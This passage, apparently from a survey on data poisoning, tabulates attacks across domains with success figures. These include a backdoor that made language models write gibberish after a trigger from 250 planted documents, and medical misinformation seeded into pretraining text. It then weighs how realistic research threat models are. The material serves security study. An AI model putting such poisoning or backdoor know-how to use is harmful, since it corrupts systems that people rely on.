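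| Network flows | Machines on the network | Analysts or security tools | Tree ensembles, neural networks | Must follow protocols; attacker can add connections but not remove them | Backdoor | 0.1% of rows gave up to 70% success; attacker ran software inside the network |
| Malware | Anyone who uploads files | Antivirus engines | Tree ensembles, neural networks | File must stay valid | Hide malware or block a harmless program | Five copies of an app (0.015%) made four of five detectors flag the original; attacker fooled the antivirus engines |
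| Vulnerable code | Public repositories | Security fixes or static analyzers | Pretrained code models | Code must compile | Backdoor | About 110 functions (0.5%) gave at least 87% success; attacker chose the functions and set their labels |
| Images | Websites and photo collections | Annotators or captions | Neural networks | Changes should be hard to see | Targeted attack or backdoor | One image changed the answer on a chosen photograph; attacker had a copy of the victim's frozen network |
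| Text | Web authors and data suppliers | None in pretraining; people or models later | Language models | Must pass text filters | Backdoor | 250 documents made models write gibberish after a trigger; attacker put them straight into the training set |
| Health and finance tables | Staff, partners and customers | Recorded outcomes | Regression, tree ensembles | Values must be plausible | Wrong predictions or hidden fraud | One false row reversed 98.7% of random forests' correct predictions; attacker wrote the row and its label |
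| Medical images and text | Hospitals and web authors | Specialists or automatic tools | Neural networks | Must look medically plausible | Missed disease or false advice | Misinformation in 0.001% of pretraining text reportedly increased harmful answers; attacker put it straight into the training set |

### Research assumptions and documented attacks

The industry survey that found poisoning to be the attack companies feared most covered only 28 organizations, according to Schwarzschild and colleagues. It measured companies' concern about attacks, not how often attacks happen.

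*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compares published attacks with a survey of practitioners and finds that the research does not closely match the conditions they describe. Most poisoning papers assumed that an attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. In the survey, either a large fraction of an organization's data came from public sources or none did. Outsiders may therefore be unable to poison some organizations' data. Other organizations rely heavily on data that outsiders can influence, though one attacker would rarely control all the public sources.

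*Mithridates* (2023) points out that platforms moderate what users post and that data collectors may limit how much they take from any one source. The resources an attacker needs therefore rise roughly in proportion to the amount of poison. An attack that needs 0.1% of the data is much more plausible than one that needs 20%, unless the attacker is an insider or publishes the whole dataset.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) calls it unrealistic, especially in industry, to assume that an attacker can see the victim's training data. Steinhardt and colleagues made this assumption deliberately, because a defense should not depend on secrecy.

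*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) similarly objects that most attack papers on language models assume an outsider can add or change training data, though developers usually control this data carefully. The objection is weaker for pretraining data, which outsiders can reach through expired domains and Wikipedia edits.

Most poisoning papers study image classifiers, but the real cases that Cinà and colleagues list involve chatbots and search engines. Besides Tay, a Chinese and a Korean chatbot learned offensive language, and people manipulated search suggestions. Extremists also uploaded pictures of portable ovens with an antisemitic label to influence Google's image search. A search engine can return a mislabeled picture just by matching its caption, so the uploads may not have changed a trained model.

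The false reports to Gmail are the clearest evidence of deliberate poisoning attempts, and the 2020 flood of ransomware samples is the best public example involving malware. Cinà and colleagues list no attacks on network flow classifiers, vulnerability predictors, hospitals or banks, though a company that found one would have little reason to publicize it.
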